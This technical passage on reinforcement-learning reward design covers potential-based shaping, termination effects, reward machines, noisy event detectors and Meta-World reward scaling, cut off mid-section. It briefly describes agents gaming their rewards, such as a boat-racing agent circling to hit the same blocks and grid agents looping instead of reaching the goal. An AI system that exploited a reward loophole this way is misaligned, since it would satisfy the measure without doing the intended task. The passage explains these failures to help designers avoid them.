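Rewarding each stage only once stops the agent from collecting more reward by waiting. But as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out, even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a robot can bring a box to its target in 40 steps by pushing it, or in 60 steps by picking it up at step 20 and carrying it. If the only reward is 1 at the end, the discounted return is 0.67 for pushing and 0.55 for carrying. Adding a single bonus of 0.25 for the pick-up raises the return for carrying to 0.75, which makes the slower method the better one, though the designer may have intended the bonus only to help the robot find any solution.

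### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a number, its potential Φ(s), which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

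This is potential-based reward shaping. It pays the agent for moving to a better state and charges it for moving to a worse one.

Let the potential be 0.25 while the robot holds the brick and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99 as before. Picking up the brick adds 0.99 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.2475 to the reward. Each further step of holding it changes the reward by 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.0025, and putting it down subtracts 0.25. If the robot holds the brick forever, the penalties for holding it have a discounted total of 0.0025 × 99 = 0.2475. This cancels the reward for picking it up, so the total is zero, compared with 25 for the per-step grasp reward.

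Picking the brick up and putting it straight down again also earns zero in total, because the penalty of 0.25 comes one step later and is discounted to 0.2475, which equals the reward for picking it up. The formula includes γ to make the two cancel. Without it, a robot that picked up the brick and put it down ten steps later would gain 0.25 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.25 ≈ 0.024, and could do it again.

The same cancellation happens with any potential and any sequence of states. Write Φ₀ for the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ for that of the next, and so on. The discounted shaping rewards for three steps are

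(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

The middle terms of this telescoping sum cancel, leaving γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀ after T steps. If the task never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. The remaining term, −Φ₀, depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. As *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes, nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

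Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer makes no assumptions about how the environment behaves or what the task rewards, no other kind of added reward is certain to preserve the best policies, apart from simple rescaling. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions against overinterpreting this result. Other forms can preserve the best policies under extra conditions, and researchers have found several.

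For simple learners that keep a table of estimated values, a reward that always adds up to the same total can still help because the potential Φ acts as a first guess at how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates with shaping rewards as it would without them if it started with Φ as its estimates. Bahrpeyma warns that this exact equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks.

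Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much the penalties for going backwards matter. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid to a goal behind a barrier with one gap. In one condition, they used the straight-line distance to the goal as a potential. In another, they rewarded every reduction in that distance but did not penalise increases. An agent could then earn a return of up to about 2 by repeatedly stepping forward, turning round and stepping back, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task. When the distance was used as a potential, the average success rate was 97% with a wall as the barrier and 61% with lava, which ended the episode if the agent stepped in it.

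The same problem occurred outside a grid, in a boat-racing game. According to Krakovna, the designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the track, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

### A potential for several stages

Ng and colleagues described potentials based on distance and on subgoals, and the brick-stacking rewards can illustrate the second kind. Suppose the potential is 0.125 when the gripper is at the brick, 0.25 when the robot has lifted it, 0.5 when the robot holds it in position above the other brick, and 0 elsewhere. Stacking gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The table compares the reward for each event with what the robot would get if it received the stage's value at every step.

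| Event | Reward for being in the stage | Reward with a potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the brick | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Lifting it | 0.25 | 0.123 |
| Holding it for another step | 0.25 | −0.003 |
| Moving it into position | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Waiting there for another step | 0.5 | −0.005 |
| Dropping it out of reach | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stacking it | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward for stacking is 0.5 here because shaping subtracts the previous potential of 0.5 from the final reward of 1. This subtraction limits how large the potential can usefully be. If the potential just before success were 1.2, the reward for the successful step would be −0.2, which would discourage an agent from finishing if it had not yet learned how the rewards add up over an episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that when the task's reward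 is 1 for success and 0 for every other step, and the agent's initial estimates are 0, all potentials should lie between 0 and 1. A task with ten stages has to fit all its potentials into that range, so the reward for each stage is smaller.

With a potential, holding the brick no longer competes with stacking it, because holding it for ever is worth nothing. A potential also limits the damage from a bad grip or a wrong reference point. A robot that flips the brick and leaves it there still gets 0.2475, but loses it over time. The robot may waste a lot of training on flipping bricks before it learns this. Potential-based shaping does not protect against a mistake in the task's own reward. If the test for a finished stack accepts an upside-down brick on the table, flipping the brick is the best policy with or without shaping.

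### Finding a good potential

The guarantee covers every potential, including useless ones. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best possible policy would get from each state. With it, the best action always earns a shaped reward of 0 and any worse action earns less. However, a designer would have to solve the task first to know this function.

In practice, designers have to estimate how far along the agent is. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents that use websites. It argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in such large environments, and gives up the guarantee in return for useful feedback. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps the potential-based form and uses a model that handles images and text to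 supply the potential, which it keeps improving during training.

The potential can change during training without breaking the guarantee, provided that each reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it reaches. Bahrpeyma describes an error that can occur in the many algorithms that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the program updates the potential of the second state in a stored step but not the first, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential avoids this error, but the agent's target still changes whenever the potential does.

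A plausible potential can be worse than no shaping. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, a potential based on straight-line distance rewards the agent for moving towards the goal even when lava is in the way. They compared it with a potential based on the shortest safe path, which goes through the gap in the lava. After three million steps, agents succeeded 93% of the time with the shortest-path potential, 76% with no shaping, and 61% with the straight-line potential. Results within each group varied so much that the difference between the last two may be due to chance. The shortest-path potential's advantage over the straight-line one was clearer, and appeared again when the agents could see less of the grid.

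To calculate the shortest path, the program needed a map of the grid, which the agent did not have. An equivalent potential for a robot arm would account for obstacles and the order in which the robot must move things. For the box behind the blocked doorway, the distance between the box and its target would be a poor potential, because the robot first has to move something else.

### What happens when an episode ends

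When an episode stops after T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀, where Φ₀ and Φ_T are the potentials of the first and last states. The proof for endless tasks leaves out the γᵀΦ_T term, which matters in practice because the agent can influence Φ_T.

Suppose the 150-step limit arrives while the robot is holding the brick, with a potential of 0.25. The leftover term is 0.99¹⁵⁰ × 0.25 ≈ 0.055, which the robot gets for doing nothing. Success at step 100 is worth only 0.37 at the start of the episode. If a failed attempt leaves the brick on the table, a robot with less than about a 15% chance of success earns more on average by continuing to hold the brick than by trying to finish the task.

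*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) proposed setting the potential to zero in every final state. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the robot had built up, so the total shaping reward is again −Φ₀ for every policy. Researchers differ about episodes that run out of time. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero there as well. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged because the task has not ended. This leaves an error of at most 4% of the largest potential with their 324-step episodes, but it would be up to 22% with 150 steps.

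Setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, if the task rewards only reaching the goal, all episodes that begin from the same start and miss the goal then have the same return. A robot that held the brick just above the right place when time ran out gets the same total as one that never moved. The paper's method therefore keeps the final potential to speed up learning, even though this may change the best policy.

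Setting the potential to zero when an episode ends can even encourage failure early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials, from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Stepping into the lava ended the episode and so raised the potential to 0. Halfway across, with the straight-line potential, this gave a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Lava was never the best choice overall, because reaching the goal gave the same total shaping reward plus the task's own reward. But during the first 500,000 steps, 53% of training episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. In simulation, these failures only waste time, but if an episode ends because a physical robot has broken something, the designer should care about failures during training as much as about the final policy.

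### Why the right reward may still not teach

Leaving the optimal policy unchanged does not guarantee that the agent will find it quickly. Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this in a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the ideal potential, the optimal value function. Every best action earned 0 and every other action earned less, but whether this made learning easy depended on the agent's initial value estimates.

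With initial estimates of 1, every action turned out worse than expected, so the agent kept switching to others it had tried less. With initial estimates of −1, a poor action could look better than all the untried ones, and the agent would repeat it. Neither agent settled on a good policy within 100,000 steps, while an agent that started from 0 learned quickly. A designer can get a similar effect by adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which is easier than controlling the initial estimates of a neural network. However, in one grid task the constant made it very rewarding to end an episode anywhere, and some agents got stuck returning to the place where time had run out.

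Slow progress causes another problem. With a positive potential, an improvement of δ earns a negative reward if

δ < ((1 − γ)/γ) × Φ(s).

Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0.25 to 0.5 while a robot carries a brick over 40 cm. At the beginning, the robot must move the brick more than about 4 mm per step to receive a positive reward. Near the end, it must move the brick more than 8 mm per step, or 16 cm per second at 20 steps per second, even though it should be slowing down to line up the bricks. The totals still cancel, so careful placement remains the best policy, but an agent that reacts mainly to immediate rewards may learn to rush.

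Negative potentials have the opposite fault of rewarding the agent for moving slightly backwards. Müller and Kudenko recommend a potential that grows exponentially. With this potential, the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is the same everywhere, provided that ordinary steps give no reward and initial estimates are 0.

Some failures are still unexplained. In the easier grid, with a wall instead of lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar limited the agent's view to 5 by 5 squares. All ten agents without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential looped and never learned it. Before discounting, looping until time ran out had earned these agents about 2.6 and reaching the goal about 2.1, which looked like the cause. Two of ten agents still failed after the researchers shifted the potential so that looping earned less than reaching the goal.

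For a robot with many joints, the main benefit of potential-based shaping may be easier tuning rather than faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to their scale. This helps when a designer would otherwise need trial and error to decide whether a grasp should earn 0.25 or 0.1.

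All of these rewards also require the current state to show which stage the robot has reached. The brick task meets this requirement because the bricks' positions show whether the robot has lifted one or stacked it. In Singh's task of visiting A and then B, the robot's position does not show whether it has been to A, so the designer has to give the reward some form of memory.

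## Describing order, memory and conditions with reward machines

Suppose a robot must fetch coffee and then go to the office, but its reward depends only on where it is. If it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office, it goes straight there without the coffee. The designer could add a reward of c for every step the robot spends at the coffee machine. Suppose the starting point, the coffee machine and the office are all 10 steps from each other, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The detour is then worthwhile only if c is above about 0.096, but leaving the coffee machine is better than staying there forever only if c is below about 0.009, so no value of c makes the robot fetch the coffee and then go to the office.

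The designer could instead reward each move along one correct route, but would have to solve the task first. Even that fails if the coffee machine is at the end of a corridor, because the robot has to walk in and then back out, and a policy that always makes the same move from the same position can't do both. Both the policy and the reward therefore need a record of whether the robot has the coffee.

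### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current step. Here, a reward expresses a task if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible return and every other policy earns less. For example, on a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction" if any of the four directions is acceptable.

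A smaller case shows why. Suppose an agent goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and must press red in either room and blue in the other. If both ways of doing this are optimal, then red and blue are both optimal choices in each room. Pressing red in both rooms is therefore also optimal, although the designer wanted to rule it out.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in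 both, so a single reward may not work across many room layouts.

These results depend on what the state contains. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Abel and colleagues later showed that a simple way of constructing a new state removes their counterexample. In the grid task, adding the agent's first direction to its position would be enough. Markov rewards can also lack things other than memory. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when such a reward can express three other classes of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the agent should be wary of risk, and modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does.

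### How a reward machine works

A reward machine adds the missing memory in a form that the designer can write down and the learning algorithm can read. It is a finite-state machine, which means that it is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them when certain events occur. Toro Icarte and Klassen define it with these parts:

- a set of event propositions, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine", each of which is true or false at every step
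- a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which returns the events that are true after action a has taken the robot from state s to state s′
- a set of machine states U, with a starting state u₀, and a set of terminal states
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state
- a reward function δᵣ, which gives the reward

At each step, the program computes

u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and r = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

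In this simple version, the reward is a number that depends on the machine state and the events. In the general version, each machine state selects a reward function of s, a and s′, so the reward can also include a penalty for using too much force.

Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee, collect the mail and take both to the office, in that order, without stepping on any of the decorations on the floor. Its machine has three working states and two terminal ones:

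| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: has nothing | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁: has coffee | Mail | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂: has coffee and mail | Office | Done | 1 |
| Any of these | Decoration | Failed | 0 |

After any other event, the machine stays where it is and gives no reward. One episode might go like this:

| Step | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
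| 4 | Office | u₀ | 0 |
| 9 | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| 15 | Office | u₁ | 0 |
| 21 | Mail | u₂ | 0 |
| 30 | Office | Done | 1 |

The robot reaches the same square three times and receives a reward only on the third visit. If it had stepped on a decoration at step 25, the episode would have ended with no reward.

The reward is Markov over the pair (s, u), but not over the robot's position s alone. The policy therefore takes the machine state u as an input too, just as Singh's robot received a bit for each finished part of its task. An office grid of 12 by 9 squares has 108 positions, so with three working states the agent has 324 pairs to learn about.

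A strict order can restrict the agent unnecessarily. If the robot may collect the mail first, the designer adds a fourth state for "has mail only", and the agent can learn to start with whichever item is closer. Allowing any order requires many more states as the list grows, because a machine that records which of k items the robot has collected needs 2ᵏ states, or 1,024 for ten items.

### Using the machine to learn faster

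An ordinary algorithm can learn from the pairs (s, u) without knowing anything else about the machine, but the reward in the example is still sparse. Toro Icarte and Klassen describe several ways to use the machine's structure to speed up learning.

A program can compute a shaping reward automatically from a reward machine. It treats the machine as a small planning problem in which the agent can trigger any event, and calculates the best return from each machine state. In the example, with γ = 0.9, these returns are 0.81 for u₀, 0.9 for u₁ and 1 for u₂. The shaping reward uses the negatives of these values as its potential, so the best policies stay the same.

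The calculation doesn't use the locations of things in the building, so it doesn't guide the robot to the coffee. It also has the same side effect as the negative potentials in the lava task, since stepping on a decoration ends the episode and gives an immediate shaping reward of 0.81, 0.9 or 1, depending on the stage.

Another approach is to learn a separate policy for each machine state. In the example, one network learns to get coffee, one to get the mail and one to reach the office. All three can learn from every step, whichever one chose the action.

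Counterfactual experience applies the same idea to a single network. After each real step, the program works out what would have happened if the machine had been in each of its other states. Suppose the robot walks into the office empty-handed. The machine actually stays in u₀, and the reward is 0. From u₁ the reward would also have been 0, but from u₂ the machine would have moved to "done" and given a reward of 1. The network learns from this example of success too, so the robot starts learning the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee.

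The extra examples are accurate because the machine state has no effect on how the robot moves. For a learner that keeps a table of values, the method still converges to an optimal policy. The method helps most when the robot can do one part of the task by accident while attempting another. It would probably add little in brick stacking, because replaying a step with an empty gripper as if the machine were in the "holding" state describes a situation that can never occur.

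A fourth method learns a policy for each transition in the reward machine, and a higher-level policy that chooses which transition to attempt next. This method often learns quickly, but each lower-level policy is trained to finish its own part as soon as possible, regardless of what follows. For example, if one coffee machine is 4 steps from the robot and 12 from the office, and another is 6 steps from the robot and 5 from the office, the robot goes to the nearer machine and takes 16 steps in total instead of 11.

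### Results in simulation

Toro Icarte and Klassen compared these methods with an ordinary learner that observed the machine state but made no other use of the machine. The last two columns give average training times for the ordinary learner and for counterfactual experience. In the first three rows, the agent learned all the tasks together.

| Domain | Tasks | Result | Ordinary | Counterfactual |
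|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 4 delivery and patrol tasks | Counterfactual experience soon solved all four optimally | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds |
| Crafting grid | 10 tasks, such as getting wood and iron to make a bridge | Much larger advantage over the ordinary learner | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes |
| Moving balls | 10 tasks of touching coloured balls in a given order | Counterfactual experience did best | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours |
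| Running robot | Laps between two points | 9 laps with counterfactual experience, about 6 with a policy per transition | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Running robot | Reaching a distant point | A policy per transition did best, in under 90 steps | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours |

The two running tasks show when each method is suitable. In the first, the robot had to turn round at each end. With a separate policy for each transition, it ran at full speed to the line and overshot. With counterfactual experience, it learned to brake early. The ordinary learner did no better than chance even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days. The second task was a straight run past a series of markers. It suited separate policies because hurrying to the next marker was almost the best strategy. Counterfactual experience was unreliable there because only reaching the final point earned a positive reward,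 and replaying steps from other machine states did not help the robot reach it more often.

Automatic shaping improved both ordinary learning and learning with counterfactual experience in the two grids. It didn't help in the continuous domains, and it made every method worse when the agent learned all the moving-ball tasks together. A potential computed from the reward machine alone may therefore not help a robot arm learn.

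Counterfactual experience reduces the practice an agent needs but requires more computation. In the crafting grid, it took nearly 40 times as long to run because the program generated examples for every machine state of all ten tasks. The extra computation may still be worthwhile, since a physical robot's time is usually more expensive than a computer's, and much of it can run in parallel.

### Temporal logic and counting

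A designer can also write the task as a formula and have a program translate it into a machine. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With F for "at some point from now on" and G for "always", the delivery task is

F(coffee ∧ F(mail ∧ F office)) ∧ G ¬decoration.

The nested F operators require the events to happen in order, and the last part forbids stepping on a decoration at any time. SPECTRL, the language with the "achieve" and "ensuring" conditions described earlier, can express the same combination of ordered goals and constraints.

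Before reward machines, a common method was to translate the formula into a finite-state machine and reward the agent for reaching an accepting state, which means the episode has satisfied the formula. This method only distinguishes episodes that satisfy the formula from those that don't, whereas a reward machine can give different rewards for different ways of finishing and can also reward progress. Toro Icarte and Klassen suggest using reward machines as a common format, so that a designer can write in any suitable language and still use the same learning algorithms. Translators into reward machines exist for several languages.

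A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that must see A some number of times, then B, then C exactly as many times as it saw A. The number changes from one episode to the next and has no upper limit, so no reward machine can describe the task.

Their solution adds counters to the machine. Each A raises a counter by one, B moves the machine to its second state, and each C lowers the counter by one. When the counter reaches zero, the agent receives a reward of 1. The machine needs only two working states. If the task were limited to at most 100 letters of each kind, a reward machine without counters could also handle it, but would need about 200 states.

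The counter makes the task easier to describe but not much easier to learn, because the agent still has to take the counter's value into account, so the number of situations grows with the highest possible count. Many repetitive jobs don't need a counter. For example, loading plates until the sink is empty takes only a loop and a detector for an empty sink.

### When the camera already shows the stage

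In the office, the machine supplies information that the robot's position leaves out. Camacho, Varley and colleagues found in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021) that a machine can help even when the robot could in principle see which stage it has reached. They trained a simulated arm to stack one red block on another, using images from a camera above the table. If the image shows two blocks, the arm should pick one up. If it shows only one, the arm is holding the other and should put it down.

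They gave each machine state a potential of γᵈ, where d is the number of transitions left before the goal. With γ = 0.7, the potential is 0.49 when both blocks are on the table, 0.7 when the arm is holding one, and 1 when they are stacked. A correct move earns 0. Trying to place a block with an empty gripper leaves the machine in the same state and earns 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147.

One version of the agent received this reward but not the machine state. It learned to aim at the blocks but could barely tell which action to take. The table gives the highest value each version estimated for picking and for placing.

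| Situation | Action | Correct value | Shaped reward only | Shaped reward and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocks on the table | Pick | 0 | −0.073 | −0.021 |
| | Place | −0.147 | −0.090 | −0.152 |
| One block in the gripper | Pick | −0.21 | −0.150 | −0.355 |
| | Place | 0 | −0.112 | −0.061 |

With the shaped reward alone, the right action came out ahead by only 0.017 and 0.038. Adding the machine state widened these gaps to 0.131 and 0.294.

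Camacho and colleagues then changed the task so that the blocks switched colour whenever the gripper was holding one. The agent without the machine state now learned just as well, which suggests that it had previously had trouble telling which stage of the task it was in. On a longer task, placing three blocks in their own bins, the agent with both the machine state and the shaped reward learned a good policy in 2,000 training updates. With only the shaped reward, it needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate, and with the machine state and a sparse reward, it never learned a good policy.

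A designer whose dense reward isn't working could therefore try giving the policy the current stage as an input before rewriting the reward. But in these experiments, hard-coded detectors in the simulator supplied the stage. A physical robot would have to get it from sensors or a trained network.

### Who writes the machine

Camacho and colleagues built their machine from recorded demonstrations instead of writing it by hand. They ran the detectors on the demonstrations, turned each distinct combination of outputs into a machine state, and connected the states that followed one another. This works when the detectors' current outputs show which stage the task has reached, so it would not recover the coffee task from the robot's position alone.

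A language model can write the machine from a description instead. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a written description and an image of each task. The model wrote the machine, the code for the event detectors and a short instruction for each machine state, which the policy received as an input. A second model criticised the result over several rounds. Agents trained with these machines solved three long grid tasks on which the comparison methods made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, they learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond.

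People still had to correct some of the machines. In one task, the model left out the possibility that the agent could drop a key after picking it up, so the machine would have stayed in the state for holding the key. In another, it included too few intermediate rewards. In all the robot-arm tasks, it rewarded the right events but in the wrong amounts, and the robot learned to grasp the object without moving it to its target. A person had to rescale the rewards. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but writing a task as a machine does not determine how large the reward for each stage should be, and poorly sized rewards also kept the brick-stacking robot from letting go.

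Reward machines make errors easier to find. A reviewer can go through the machine one state at a time and check, for example, what happens in each state if the agent drops a key. This is harder with a long formula of weighted distances.

### When a detector is wrong

All these methods need the labelling function to report events correctly, and Toro Icarte and Klassen acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many problems. A reward machine is particularly sensitive to false alarms because its state stores them. If the coffee detector goes off by mistake, the machine moves to u₁ and stays there, and the robot later collects the delivery reward without delivering any coffee. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%.

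A detector that sounds accurate can still be wrong half the time it goes off. Suppose it gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether or not the robot is at the coffee machine, and the robot is there on one step in 100. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a detection is real is

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) keeps a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. If the machine is certainly in u₀ and a coffee detection has an 80% chance of being real, the probabilities become 80% for u₁ and 20% for u₀. The shaping potential is the average of the machine states' potentials, weighted by these probabilities.

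Their agent also learns the reward machine. It records the noisy events of each episode, and a logic program searches for a short set of rules that explains most of the outcomes. When the current machine no longer fits the evidence, the agent learns a new one and restarts its policy from scratch.

They tested this on three tasks in the office grid. When only the detectors for the first event were noisy, the agents often matched the performance of agents given a handmade machine, in a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were the noisiest version of one task and the two noisiest versions of the hardest task, visiting four places in order. When all the detectors needed for the coffee task were noisy, the method worked reliably if at least about 75% of detections were real. At 50%, training hadn't finished after 24 hours.

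A simpler option is to accept any event whose probability is above a threshold. When detections had an 80% chance of being real, a threshold of 70% worked well, but a threshold of 90% made learning impossible because the agent ignored every detection. Choosing a suitable threshold requires knowing the detector's error rate, as does the belief method.

Parać and colleagues also assume that the agent knows for certain whether each episode ended in success, in failure or without a result. On a physical robot, this information comes from another detector, and if the detector wrongly reports a success, the agent will learn a reward machine that treats that episode as a success.

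## Rewarding many categories of task at once

Designing the reward for even a single task can take weeks. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) describes the handwritten dense reward for opening a cabinet door in ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The reward is more than 100 lines of code and combines about ten terms, including the distance from the gripper to the handle, the angle of the gripper, the speed of the handle and how far the door has opened. Each term has one to four settings, such as a scale or an upper limit, so the designers had more than 20 numbers to tune. They spent over a month on the reward.

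Part of the difficulty is making the reward terms fit together. While opening the door, the robot can earn up to 1.5 per step for the door's speed. Once the door is open, the robot should hold it still, so the speed term stops. Removing that term alone would lower the reward just as the robot succeeds, so the code adds the 1.5 back, plus another 2 for reaching the new stage.

The finished reward works for a family of tasks, here cabinets of different shapes and sizes. According to a comment in the code, its calculation of grip angles only handles horizontal and vertical handles. A different task category, such as turning on a tap, needs a new reward. At a month each, 50 categories would take one designer more than four years. Most categories are probably easier than a cabinet door, but designers who face dozens of them still look for ways to reuse what they have written.

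### Adapting one reward to fifty tasks

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of 50 task categories for a simulated Sawyer arm, including opening drawers, pressing buttons and putting a ball through a hoop. The positions of objects and goals vary within each category. Its main purpose is to train one policy on many categories, in the hope that what the policy learns about grasping in one will help in the others. The score is the average success rate, so designers can change the rewards without changing how they judge the result.

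The designers made the first set of rewards by writing one and adapting it. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, describe the original as a reward for picking up an object and placing it at a target, and an appendix specifies the version with a wall in the way. It led the robot through six steps:

1. Move above the object and open the gripper.
2. Move down.
3. Close the gripper, and remember having done so.
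4. Rise high enough to clear any wall.
5. Move above the target.
6. Move down to the target.

For each new category, the designers removed the steps it didn't need. When the task was reaching for a point, for instance, they kept only the step of approaching a target.

This was quick and worked reasonably well for some tasks. For others, a policy could maximise the reward and still rarely succeed. The memory in the third step also made the reward non-Markov.

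### The second set of rewards

The designers then wrote 50 new rewards, most of them unique, with four aims. They found the first three hard to satisfy together.

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| PPO, trained on one task at a time, should reach a high success rate within 20 million steps | About 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks |
| The reward should not prescribe movements, such as rising to avoid an obstacle, that success does not require | The rewards mark important states, such as holding the object, but contain little about obstacles |
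| All tasks should have rewards of similar size | Rewards range from about 0.1 to 10 |
| The reward should depend only on the current state | The rewards contain no explicit information about time |

To meet these aims, they wrote each reward as a set of conditions that can be partly true. A condition such as "the gripper is at the object" has a value of 1 when it holds and falls gradually towards 0 as the gripper moves away. When two conditions should hold together, the reward usually combines their values a and b with the Hamacher product:

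ab / (a + b − ab).

If conditions a and b are both half satisfied, the result is 0.33. If a is fully satisfied and b is half satisfied, the result is 0.5, the value of b. A fully satisfied condition therefore doesn't change the result, so a designer can add a condition that keeps the gripper away from an obstacle without affecting the reward when the gripper is clear of it. When satisfying either condition is enough, the reward uses a weighted sum instead.

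The new reward for picking and placing shows how these parts combine. Before lifting the object, the robot earns at most 1 per step. After lifting it, the robot earns another 1, plus up to 5 more as the object approaches the target. When the object is within 5 cm of the target, the total is 10. This avoids the brick-stacking robot's problem, because a robot that waits just outside that range gets at most 7 per step, and it doesn't have to let go of the object to get the full 10.

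On this task, the first reward started slightly below zero and peaked at around 1,200 per step, while the second runs from 0 to 10. The designers also tried a maximum of 1, which doesn't change the best policies, but 10 worked significantly better with PPO.

### Why scale matters when tasks share a network

An odd reward scale often does little harm when each task has its own policy, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. It becomes a problem when one network has to estimate values for several tasks.

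Suppose one task gives a reward of up to 1,200 per step and another up to 10. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible returns are about 120,000 and 1,000. If the network's estimates are wrong by 10% on both tasks, the errors are 12,000 and 100. Training usually minimises the squared error, which is 144 million for the first task and 10,000 for the second. Reducing the first figure by 1% lowers the total 144 times as much as eliminating the second, so training mostly improves the estimates for the first task. Because the policy uses these estimates to choose actions, it can stay poor at the second task for a long time.

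Yu and colleagues warn that rewards with different scales or structures can also hide what tasks have in common. Moving the gripper towards a drawer handle is much like moving it towards a door handle, but if one reward rises by 100 along the way and the other by 1, the network has to learn two very different sets of values.

McLean and colleagues tested three algorithms with each set of rewards. All three train one policy on many tasks. Soft Modularization and PaCo use different methods to determine which parts of a network the tasks share, and MOORE gives the tasks a shared set of specialised sub-networks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

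| Algorithm | 10 tasks, first rewards | 10 tasks, second rewards | 50 tasks, first rewards | 50 tasks, second rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

All three algorithms did better with the second rewards. On ten tasks, the gain ranged from 13.5 points for Soft Modularization to 47.4 for PaCo. A designer who had tried PaCo with only the first rewards might have given up on it. In these figures, the gain is smaller with 50 tasks for every algorithm, although McLean and colleagues write that it grows.

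McLean and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to scale, which is plausible but hard to confirm because the second rewards differ from the first in shape as well as size. A third condition that divided each of the first rewards by its own maximum would have helped separate the two effects. They also report that the value network's error was much lower with the second rewards. But that error is measured in squared units of reward, so making every reward 120 times smaller would cut it by a factor of 14,400 even if the estimates were no more accurate.

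MAML and RL², two algorithms that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks, provide better evidence. MAML performed about the same with both sets of rewards. In this implementation, it fits a simple value estimate to each batch of experience, which keeps the training signal at a moderate size whatever the reward scale. RL², which also gives the policy the raw rewards as an input, did much worse with the first set. Both results are consistent with an effect of reward scale. However, MAML's success rates on new tasks were modest throughout, which may have hidden an effect of the rewards' shape.

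### An unrecorded change and a false ranking

The second set of rewards overwrote the first in Meta-World's code, and nobody documented the change properly. Researchers kept publishing success rates for "Meta-World" without saying which rewards they had used, and others copied those results into their own comparisons.

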